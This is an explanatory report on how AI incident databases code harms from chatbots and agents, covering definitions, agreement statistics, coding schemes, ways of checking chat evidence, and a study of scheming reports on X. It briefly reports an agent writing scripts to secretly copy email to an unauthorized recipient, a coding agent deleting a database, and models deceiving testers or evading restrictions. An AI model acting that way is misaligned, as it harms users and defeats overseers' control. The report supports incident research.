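# Coding Incidents That Involve Generative AI, Autonomous Agents and Frontier Models

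## Incident records and how they are coded

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its editors work mostly from news stories, court filings and company statements, and they describe every event using the same set of fields, which cover who built the system, who deployed it, what happened and who was harmed. Coding means filling in those fields. A coding scheme, which the databases usually call a "taxonomy", consists of the fields, the values allowed in each, and the instructions for choosing among those values. The coder is the person or language model that chooses them.

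*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists three commonly cited collections of AI incidents. Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), which held more than 750 incidents, backed by over 3,000 source documents, when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that uses language models to collect incidents from the daily news. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It had more than 1,500 entries when Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues used it for *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024).

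### From a news story to filled-in fields

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the case as an example several times, and its rules show how such an event gets from a newspaper into the database.

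The editor begins with a report, meaning one source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's own account. The editor stores its title, author, date, address and full text without rewriting any of it. The incident record is separate and has its own number. Editors write it themselves, with a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, a date and the fields. One incident can have many reports. If a second newspaper covers the motion, or the judge imposes a sanction, the editor attaches the new document to the existing record instead of opening another.

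Before opening a record, the editor checks that the source describes a specific event, that the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A made-up citation passes this check if it is filed with a court, because it burdens the judge and the other side, but not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. The editor dates the incident to the filing, even if the press noticed it much later.

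Under those rules, and supposing that no source identifies the tool, the fields for parties and systems would come out roughly like this:

| Field | Specific value | Reusable class |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Generative AI developers |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP | Law firms |
| Harmed parties | The parties in the case; the bankruptcy court | Parties to legal proceedings; courts |
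| Implicated systems | None | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems |

The specific value makes the record precise, and the class lets people find similar events. The record does not name the developer because Atherton and McGregor forbid guessing the developer's identity from a law firm's client list or from which tools are popular.

Outside groups add their own coding schemes to these basic fields. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three, which cover harm, technical failure and type of risk. For most fields in these schemes, the coder must pick from a closed list of values. One scheme on the site has a field called "Harm nearly missed?" with three possible values. Of the 100 incidents listed under that field, 41 are coded "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown". For those 44, the coders could not tell from the sources whether anyone had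 been harmed.

"Unknown" is an ambiguous value, since it can mean that the sources don't give the information, that they contradict each other, or that the coder did not look very hard. Atherton and McGregor want it kept out of the party fields, where it adds no information but is counted in the statistics as if it were a real actor. They prefer a role that the evidence supports, such as "scammers", or an empty field. That seems right for lists of names. For a graded field such as severity, an empty cell is worse than "unknown", because nobody can tell later whether the coder searched and found nothing or skipped the field. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, which covers technical failure, the coder marks each label as "known" or "potential".

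Paeth and colleagues found that only 214 of the roughly 750 incidents had been coded for harm, and only 188 for technical failure. Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had yet applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

The OECD's method requires much less human labor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that groups articles into events, after which a small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards the irrelevant ones and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model writes the summary and fills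 in harm type, severity, country and affected parties from three top-ranked articles. About 1,000 events enter the process each day, and between 10 and 30 remain at the end (the OECD gives both figures).

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A lawsuit filed months later, which may be the first document to quote the chat logs, could therefore count as a new event in the monitor, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the existing record. For this reason alone, raw counts from the two collections are not comparable. AIID's counts also do not give rates of harm. Atherton and McGregor warn that English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented, and that there is no figure for the amount of AI use that produced the incidents.

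### Measuring whether coders agree

When two careful people read the same reports and fill in a field differently, the difference comes from the coders. Projects guard against this by having more than one person code the same incidents. For the harm scheme of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, two annotators classify every incident independently before a peer review, according to AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the volunteers behind AIAAIC's harm classification compared their annotations each week and reworded the definitions where their annotations differed.

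The obvious measure is the share of records on which two coders choose the same value. It flatters fields in which one value dominates. The AIID scheme with the near-miss question also has a field for intent, in which 72 of 100 incidents are accidents, 24 unclear and 4 deliberate or expected. Two coders who handed out those labels at random, in those proportions, would still agree about 58 percent of the time (0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04²). Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this into account:

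kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If the two coders agree on 80 records out of 100, kappa for the intent field is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If the three intent values were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and the same 80 records would give a kappa of 0.70. Comparing kappas across fields with very different distributions therefore requires some care.

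Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That suits a field like country. It does not suit a severity scale from 1 to 5, where a coder who writes 4 against a colleague's 5 has nearly agreed and one who writes 1 has not. Weighted kappa gives each pair of values a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

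With linear penalties, a pair of ratings of 4 and 5 receives a penalty of 1, and a pair of 1 and 5 receives a penalty of 4. With squared penalties, these become 1 and 16. The choice can change the result considerably, so a weighted kappa means little unless researchers state which penalties they used. "Unknown" has no position on the scale, so researchers have to treat it separately or leave those records out. Neither statistic measures accuracy, because two coders who trust the same mistaken article can agree perfectly.

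### What counts as an incident

Incident collections generally define an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something or someone had not stopped it. Collections differ on whether near misses count as incidents.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public claims and do not rule on them. It also requires an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that failed the definition, and AIID created a looser category, the issue, for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system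 prevented the harm, so a robot that a worker unplugs before it causes harm qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

In the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and use includes misuse. The definition of a hazard is the same, except that "could plausibly lead to" replaces "leads to". Near misses therefore count as hazards rather than incidents, as do risks that never came close to harming anyone.

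AIAAIC's position is harder to establish because its definition of an incident appears in two wordings. Both describe a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The version that Sidhu and colleagues quote also includes the condition that the event "causes or potentially causes harm", which is missing from the version in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. The repository holds issues as well as incidents, and in its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

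The table uses an invented event to show the differences. A pharmacy's website assistant tells a customer that she can safely double her dose of a blood thinner. She mentions the advice when she collects her tablets, the pharmacist stops her, and a local newspaper runs the story. The second row is this event, and each of the other rows changes one detail. The entries apply the published wording, and the AIAAIC column involves the most guesswork.

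| What happens | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the double dose and lands in hospital | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public |
| The pharmacist stops her | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Doubtful: public, but hardly an emergency |
| The assistant's own filter withholds the answer | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Probably excluded |
| A researcher draws out the same answer in a test | Issue at most | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Possibly an issue |

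*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides incidents into harm events and near misses, as AIID does, and reports that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Paeth and colleagues expected AIID to align its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue" as the official term. Coders can work around most of these differences by recording whether harm occurred in a separate field, much as CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur. Anyone who later wants to find the incidents in AIID's data that fit the OECD's definition can then filter out the near misses.

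### The layers of a generative AI product

The pharmacy's assistant looks like a single system to the customer, but several organizations probably contributed to it. Many of the newer fields record which part did what.

The bottom layer is the model, a large language model that a model developer trained for general use. The scaffold is the code around the model that assembles its input (standing instructions, the customer's question, a passage from a drug leaflet), runs any tools such as a stock lookup, and passes the answer through a filter. The application is the finished product, "the pharmacy assistant", which an application builder put together from the model, scaffold, instructions and filters. The deployment surface is the channel through which people reach the model, here a chat window on the pharmacy's website. The pharmacy chain is the deployer and the customer is the user.

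The bad dosage advice could have started at any of these points. The model may have learned something false. The scaffold may have cut the leaflet off before the warning, or the builder may have told the assistant to keep answers short and not send people to the counter. Perhaps the pharmacy uploaded last year's leaflet, or the customer mistyped the name of her drug. Each cause needs a different fix by a different party, and readers can rarely tell from a newspaper story which it was.

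AIID's basic fields combine the layers. AIID defines a developer as anyone who "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology, so the model developer and the application builder share a field. It defines a deployer as anyone who selected, operated or intentionally used the system, and Atherton and McGregor's examples range from schools and employers to users and attackers. The implicated-systems field can list both the product and the model, but it doesn't show how they are connected. This was less of a problem for a self-driving car whose maker wrote the software and ran the fleet.

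### Where generative systems strain the record

Conversational harm is hard to record in fields built around a discrete event. A chatbot may reinforce a user's delusion over several weeks without sending any single message that an editor could call the event, and reporters cannot see the damage to the user's mind. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive answer is not enough, and that they should look for reliance, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. These criteria are sensible, but the coder must still decide when the harm began.

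Agents, systems that act through tools over many steps, raise different questions. When a coding agent deletes a company's database, it is useful to know what permissions the agent had, whether a person approved the command and whether anyone could restore the data. AIID now has a class for AI agent systems, which editors may apply only where the evidence shows consequential, multi-step execution. The class records the kind of system involved but not these details.

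Deliberate misuse is hard to code in the fields for technical failure. A criminal who clones a voice for a scam may be using a tool that worked exactly as its maker intended, in which case there is no malfunction to code. If he first had to jailbreak a model, meaning find an input that gets it to do what its safeguards should refuse, then a safeguard failed, and the coder needs a way to record both that failure and the person who deliberately caused it.

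The remaining difficulty is how to code misbehavior that harms nobody. A model might deceive its testers or try to get around a restriction during an evaluation, and the developer might publish the transcript. AIID's editors exclude failures that stay inside testing by default. Under the OECD's wording, a coder who thought harm could plausibly follow would record the case as a hazard. The hazard category would then include both observed acts by real systems and risks that someone has only described.

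## The main schemes and their revisions for generative AI

The two most prominent schemes on AIID, CSET's harm scheme and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), were developed before chatbots dominated AI news. CSET created the first edition of its scheme in 2021, and GMF appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The OECD's reporting framework dates from early 2025 but takes some of its fields from those two. All three schemes still work reasonably well for a face recognition system or a self-driving car, but each has different fields that cause problems when applied to chatbots.

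### CSET's harm scheme

CSET defines AI harm by four elements: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link that the coder can establish between the harm and the system's behavior. The link is sufficient if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if the AI was not the only cause. CSET excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so the train's AI had nothing to do with the crash. It also excludes a formula that hospitals used for decades and that underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients, because the formula was a fixed equation and not an AI system.

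The scheme then divides harm into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property, and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as discrimination, usually can't be observed directly, although its effects may be. CSET separated the two because its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident they reviewed, an automatic camera at a 2020 Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some annotators would call that an inconvenience, and others would call it emotional distress for the fans or the referee.

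The other division is between harm that occurred (a harm event) and harm that may occur (a harm issue). In the edition for AIID, tangible harm also has a middle level, the near miss. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the coder records an event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if a pedestrian jumps clear, and an issue if the intersection is empty. CSET does not make this division for intangible harm because news reports rarely contain enough detail to support it.

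That choice is a bigger problem for chatbots than for cars, because much of the harm chatbots do is intangible. The AIID edition also records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. CSET names privacy violations and psychological harm as relevant but gives them no field. In its own example of deepfake pornography, CSET describes the harm to the victim as reputational and psychological, but the coder can record only the content and perhaps a violation of rights.

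The two editions differ most in how they treat severity. CSET's first edition, which it applied to 100 incidents, had one overall severity scale. On that scale, according to the definitions on the AI Incident Database, "moderate" harm covered people who were injured and people who were "nearly injured". The second edition, from 2023, has no overall severity field, and CSET left severity and spread for later work. The coder counts deaths and injuries instead, and a scraped elbow counts as one injury just as a lost limb does. (AIID labels this second edition "CSETv1", which is confusing.)

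Several of the descriptive fields have become less useful. "AI tools and methods" is a free-text field, and the suggested entries on the AI Incident Database include decision trees, random forest, clustering, neural networks and "NLP/text analytics". These entries can distinguish a credit-scoring model from a vision system, but nearly every chatbot incident would get "neural networks" and "NLP/text analytics". If 95 of 100 new incidents had the same value, two incidents picked at random would differ on the field only about 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.95² − 0.05²), compared with 80 percent for a field with five equally common values. Sidhu and colleagues describe a variant of the problem, in which a list of technologies that predates the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, would put most new incidents under "other".

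The coder also answers eight questions about whether harm was to be expected in the setting. *CSETv1 Charts*, a page of statistics on AIID, explains that systems that handle physical objects are more likely to cause injury, and entertainment systems less likely, partly because people expect less truth from entertainment. A companion chatbot is arguably entertainment and touches no physical objects, so both answers would suggest that harm was unlikely. The sector field has a similar weakness. In *CSETv1 Charts*, information and communication has 82 incidents, more than twice as many as any other sector. A general-purpose chatbot that helps with homework, invoices and medical questions would probably be classified there too, whatever the user was doing when the harm occurred. Another field records whether the AI was interacting with another AI, with a note that this "happens very rarely", but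 the answer would always be yes for a product built from several cooperating agents.

### Goals, Methods, and Failures

CSET's first edition had a few broad causes, such as robustness failure. GMF goes much further into the technology and leaves harm out. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe its three parts:

- The goal is what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition.
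- The methods and technologies are how it worked, for example with a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition.
- The failure causes are the technical reasons for the bad outcome, such as concept drift, where the world changes after training and the model no longer fits it.

Journalists rarely know most of this, so GMF has coders mark each label as "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is only probable. Coders also attach the passages that support the label and can explain their choice in a comment. In the first batch of 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were "potential". Each incident had on average 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 failure causes, which suggests that coders often listed several possible causes because they could not settle on one.

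To fill in the unknown parts, the coder takes the goal from the news report and retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal. From the technologies in those incidents and expert knowledge, the coder infers which technology the new system probably used. The coder then looks up past failures of that technology and infers the likely cause of the new incident.

The search works when each step narrows the possibilities. Face recognition systems use a limited range of designs, which fail in a limited number of familiar ways. With a general-purpose model, the goal is "chatbot" and the technology is a transformer, so the search returns every earlier chatbot incident, from bad medical advice to leaked data. The failure causes fit poorly too. "Underfitting" and "limited dataset" make sense for a model trained for one task on data collected for that task, but they are of little use when the fault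 lies in an application builder's instructions, a document the scaffold retrieved or the course of a long conversation.

The existing labels reflect the incidents that coders started with. In AI Incident Database's *GMF*, the most common known technologies are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation (50) and convolutional neural networks (47). "Transformer" is listed among the common potential technologies, with 33 incidents. The most common known goal is autonomous driving (37), and chatbots are third (18). GMF's large advantage over a closed list is that Pittaras and McGregor left the tags open, so a coder who needs "prompt injection" as a failure cause can add it without waiting for a new edition. "Misinformation generation hazard", which fits language models well, already applies to 36 incidents. The drawback is that two coders may give the same failure different names,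 which somebody has to merge later.

### The OECD's framework and its monitor

The OECD designed its framework as a reporting form for governments and anyone else who wants to submit an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD collected 88 candidate criteria from AIID and three of its own sources: its classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, and its incidents monitor, AIM. It kept 10 criteria because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, and another 19 because they added something important that the 10 did not cover. Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory.

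| Group | Candidates | Kept | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title\*; description\*; how the system relates to the incident\*; submitter\*; supporting material\*; date; country; system name and version; developer and/or deployer |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity\*; harm type\*; amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups; effects on rights; related OECD principles |
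| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task; autonomy level |
| Other | 6 | 3 | Action taken; steps to reproduce; additional information |

The cuts were deepest in the technical groups, where the number of candidates on data and models fell from 25 to 4. That is sensible for a public form, because most people who submit an incident know little about how the system worked.

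The permitted values suit generative AI better than CSET's do. The list of harm types includes psychological and reputational harm, and the list of tasks includes chatbots and content generation. However, "overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single value for how the system relates to the incident, so a patient who trusted a chatbot too much gets the same label as a criminal who used one for fraud, unless the submitter explains the difference in the text box. Every major chatbot gets the top value for breadth of deployment, a field meant to separate pilot projects from products used across many countries. Unintended use is hard to identify when the developer sells the product as an assistant for almost anything. The steps to reproduce an incident may not work, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

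The severity field has a different problem that generative AI did not cause. Its five values (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) combine whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. Treating the list as a ranking therefore places a hazard that could have killed thousands below an incident with one minor injury.

AIM's fields partly overlap with the framework's. Perset and colleagues count 27, including harm type, severity, affected groups, industry, the most closely related OECD principle, future threats, and an explanation of why the event is an AI incident. Language models assign the main labels from news articles. At the time of the paper, AIM's severity values related mostly to physical harm and included hazard, injury and death. These values are reasonable for incidents with robots or cars, but they have no obvious place for a user who loses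 her savings to a voice-cloning scam or spends months in a delusion. The paper's summary of the fields also lists none for the product, model or developer, so a reader who wants every incident involving a particular model has to search the text.

### One chatbot incident under three schemes

The pharmacy assistant is a convenient test case. Suppose the customer takes the double dose of blood thinner and is hospitalized, and the newspaper reports only that she followed the chatbot's advice.

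| Scheme | Likely values | What the coder has no field for |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | Tangible harm event; one injury, no deaths; detrimental content; human language technologies | The seriousness of the injury; whether the error came from the model, the leaflet or the builder's instructions |
| GMF | Goal: chatbot (known). Technology: transformer (potential). Failure: misinformation generation hazard (known) | The injury itself; what the scaffold and the filters did |
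| OECD framework | Physical harm; incident or serious incident; direct cause, perhaps with overreliance; chatbot task | The separate roles of the model developer, the builder and the pharmacy; a fault in the leaflet or the filter, except as free text |

AIID's basic fields make up for some of this, since editors name the harmed parties regardless of which scheme a coder adds later. None of the three schemes has a field for the conversation, such as what the customer asked, whether she mentioned her other medicines and whether the assistant also told her to check with a pharmacist. These details could all matter more to the cause than the type of neural network.

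### What has changed since

CSET annotated incidents from June 2022 to June 2024. In 2023 it wrote that future editions of its framework might add more kinds of intangible harm, but it has published no third edition, and in September 2026 the second was still the newest CSET scheme listed on the AI Incident Database (AIID). CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a later report that also draws on AIID's incidents, refers to the framework as earlier work.

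GMF has no official revision for language models either. Its open tags make a revision less necessary, but nobody has published an agreed set of tags for failures such as jailbreaks or scaffold faults.

The OECD planned to let the public submit incidents to AIM and to tag news stories with the criteria from the new framework. It has since added "Hazards" to the monitor's name. It does not appear to have revised AIM's categories or the 29 criteria to account for generative AI.

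The most substantial revision came from outside all three organizations. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that Mylius built as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A language model reads all the reports on an incident, summarizes the harm and classifies the risk. A second call to the model then rates severity from the structured summary alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to errors. He based its ten harm categories on CSET's. Five cover tangible harm: bodily injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are toxic content, discrimination, loss of privacy, violations of people's rights, and harm to democracy.

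The tool became the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and also applies other schemes, including MIT's own classification of causes. This seems to contradict Sidhu and colleagues' finding that no scheme covers all of AIID, but they were probably describing the labels that AIID itself hosts.

The severity scale now has thirteen categories. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists the additions as psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The page is undated, but the extension probably came after MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). In that small study comparing language models with human reviewers, the reviewers still rated ten harm types.

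Psychological harm fills a gap that CSET had acknowledged. The other two additions mostly divide an existing category, because CSET's definition of detrimental content already includes both misinformation and sexual abuse material. The split is still useful because a false news story and an image of child abuse have little in common, and policymakers need to count them separately. It also suits the database's current contents, since around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

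Each of the thirteen categories gets a rating on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can rate highly in several categories, so adding up the category counts could count it more than once. Mylius cautions that levels are not equivalent across categories, so a "3" for financial loss and a "3" for physical harm are not necessarily equally bad. The scale rates single incidents and leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses.

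The lowest level, "negligible", is a weak point because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An incident in which a user was reportedly briefly upset can therefore get the same value as one where the reports don't mention the user's state of mind. This could matter a great deal for psychological harm, but it matters little for physical harm because newspapers usually report injuries.

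The tracker's extension covers only harm and adds nothing about the scaffold, the instructions or the conversation. The coder would give the pharmacy incident a physical harm rating, which CSET's second edition lacks, but would still have nowhere to record where the bad advice came from.

### Adding fields or replacing the scheme

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* proposes a new scheme for generative AI alone instead of revising an older one. The scheme traces each harm from the failure behind it to the people it affected, and is based on 499 reported incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Coders using such a scheme do not have to work around categories for other kinds of AI, such as random forests and object detection. But incidents from before generative AI have not been coded under it, and neither have present-day incidents with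 self-driving cars or welfare algorithms. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots cause more discrimination than the older systems did would have to recode the older incidents.

Adding to an existing scheme can also damage comparisons, and how much depends on the type of field. Suppose coders must choose one harm type per incident, and they put 40 of every 100 incidents under "toxic content". If the editors then add "epistemic harm" to the list and 15 of those 40 move there, toxic content appears to fall by more than a third in a single year, even though the mix of incidents is the same.

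The usual repair is to code one sample of incidents under both lists and calculate a conversion ratio:

ratio = incidents in the category under the new list / incidents in the category under the old list

The ratio here is 25/40, or 0.625, and multiplying the earlier counts by it makes them roughly comparable with the later ones. This correction works only if the mix of incidents in the old category stayed the same, and generative AI probably changed that mix. A ratio from 2026 incidents would misstate the figures for 2019, when far less of the toxic content was machine-written misinformation.

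MIT's design avoids most of this because every category has its own rating. Adding a category for psychological harm does not lower the rating for physical harm, and the ten older series can continue as long as the coder does not start rating toxic content lower once epistemic harm has its own category.

Mylius argues that automated coding further reduces the work, since a language model can apply a new scheme to old incidents and combine separately coded collections in one structure. This argument is strong for AIID, where human coders never got through the backlog. However, the model can only use what reporters wrote at the time. If journalists in 2018 rarely asked whether a user was distressed, the model will code old incidents as "negligible" for psychological harm, and the chart will show a rise that partly reflects a change in journalism. The results also depend on the model used. MIT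 plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so some trends may change even if no incidents are added.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) sets out what it wants from new schemes in its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which it posted on a test version of its site. New schemes should not substantially duplicate existing ones, and ideally coders can map them onto other major schemes. AIID also prefers owners who will maintain a scheme and keep applying it to new incidents. CSET stopped applying its scheme in 2024, so the scheme would have difficulty meeting that last preference today.

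For harm, extending the existing fields seems clearly better than replacing them. Injury, financial loss and discrimination mean much the same whether the cause is a chatbot or a credit-scoring model, and a long series of comparable figures is worth keeping. But a technology field does little to distinguish new incidents when almost all of them are coded "transformer", so editors could close it to new entries and start separate fields for the model, the scaffold and the deployment surface. In either case, each new field needs a recorded start date and a value for "not assessed", which the tracker's scale lacks.

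## Checking evidence of what a model said or did

Someone has to establish that the pharmacy assistant gave the advice before anyone can code the harm from it. An incident record can easily omit this step. For example, in July 2026 the OECD's monitor had an entry about an Anthropic model titled "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". The entry's summary attributes the story to a viral Reddit post.

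### Kinds of evidence, strongest first

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider log | The full input, including hidden instructions and memory; the model version; the output; any tool calls | What happened outside the provider's systems; why the model did it |
| Court exhibit | Text that one party put before a judge and the other side could dispute | What the party left out; whether the original was a log or a screenshot |
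| Public share link | A conversation stored on the chatbot company's server | Custom instructions, memory, earlier sessions, discarded answers |
| Screen recording | The order and timing of what appeared on the screen | What happened before the recording; whether the page was genuine |
| Screenshot | What one image displays | Whether anyone altered it; what came before and after |
| Recollection | What the person experienced and how it affected them | Exact wording, order and model version |

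Provider logs rank above other evidence only if they are complete, and the provider usually decides what to publish. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case in which OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, so outsiders would have had nothing to notice. OpenAI knew what the agent had written but was "uncertain" why, so even good logs may not reveal the cause. Paeth and colleagues add that logs may capture too little, or that someone may destroy or corrupt them. A model running on a user's own computer leaves no provider log.

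A court exhibit is only as reliable as the material it copies. A chat log that a developer hands over under a court order is nearly as strong as the original, but a plaintiff's screenshot doesn't become more reliable by being filed in court. US federal courts admit a document if there is enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, which is well short of proof. A complaint is weaker evidence than an exhibit because it contains only one side's allegations.

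Screenshots are easy to fake. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot, and software that looks for altered pixels would find nothing because the image itself is unedited. Agents often leave better evidence, such as a code change on a hosting site or a package in a public registry, where a third party holds the record.

### What a share link leaves out

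A share link is a web address where a chatbot company displays a saved conversation. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of AI misbehavior reported on X, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) write that these links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is mostly right in a narrow sense, because the text is on the company's server and the user can't rewrite the model's answers there. The coder should still check that the address belongs to the company.

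A shared conversation may not show everything the model received. ChatGPT's sharing window has carried a notice that custom instructions, the standing requests a user saves in the settings, stay private. Suppose a user saves the instruction "when I ask about the weather, confess that you are copying yourself to other computers", asks about the weather and shares the result. The page would mislead readers even though the model did write the confession, because the instruction that prompted it would be hidden.

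Memory, a feature that carries notes from one conversation into the next, can have the same effect even when the user doesn't intend to deceive anyone. After weeks of role-play about a captive AI, a model might answer an innocent question in character. A user can also regenerate an answer twenty times and share only the most alarming version. The coder should ask the user for a recording that shows the custom instructions and saved memories, and should archive the link immediately, since the user can delete it.

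### Why re-running the prompt rarely settles it

Entering the same prompt again may not reproduce a reported answer, because the software usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model assigns. The developer may also have changed the model or its system prompt (instructions that users don't see) without changing the name in the menu. Programmers can often reach a dated version through an API, but an API request does not include the chat app's system prompt or the memories the app has saved about the user. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can run it only if it was an open-weight model and somebody kept the files.

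The effect of chance is easy to calculate. If a prompt triggers the behavior with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the behavior occurs in 1 percent of runs, a test of 20 runs has an 82 percent chance of missing it, and it takes 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If none of n runs shows the behavior, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, so 60 clean runs make a rate above 5 percent unlikely. Much lower rates still matter for a popular product, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 cases in a million similar conversations.

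A reproduction attempt that other people can interpret would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide beforehand what counts as success: the same words, the same claim or the same action.
2. Use the original app and the exact version if it is still available. Otherwise use the closest version, and record that it is a different one.
3. Rebuild the context, including earlier messages, files, custom instructions and memories. Turn off web search if the original session didn't use it, because the chatbot might find the viral post and repeat it.
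4. Fix the number of runs in advance and start a new conversation for each. Sixty is a reasonable default, and 300 makes sense for a serious allegation about rare behavior. For an agent, use a copy of the environment with dummy data and no working passwords.
5. Do a second set of runs with a suspected missing ingredient, such as an instruction to play a role.
6. Record the date, app, version, settings, full input and every output, including the uneventful ones, and report the result as a fraction, such as 4 of 60.

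Reproducing the behavior shows that the system can produce it, which makes it more plausible that the report is honest, but doesn't show that the system did so on the day in question. If the second set of attempts succeeds and the first does not, the poster may have left something out. A failure to reproduce the behavior never proves that a screenshot is fake, but a failure with the same version and full context is real evidence against a claim that the system "always" does this. A failure with a newer version means very little, because the developer may have fixed the problem after the post spread.

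### *Scheming in the wild*

Nobody can run this procedure on thousands of social media posts, so Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had language models judge the posts. Their study, published in April 2026 with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, was a search for scheming. They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, which are goals that differ from what the system's developer or deployer intends. They also count "scheming-related" behavior that is only covert or only misaligned, such as deleting files against instructions.

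They collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a share link. A cheap language model, which they told to keep borderline cases, reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, then scored each post from 0 to 9. They counted the 895 posts that scored at least 5 as "credible" reports, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

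| Score | Meaning, in short | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
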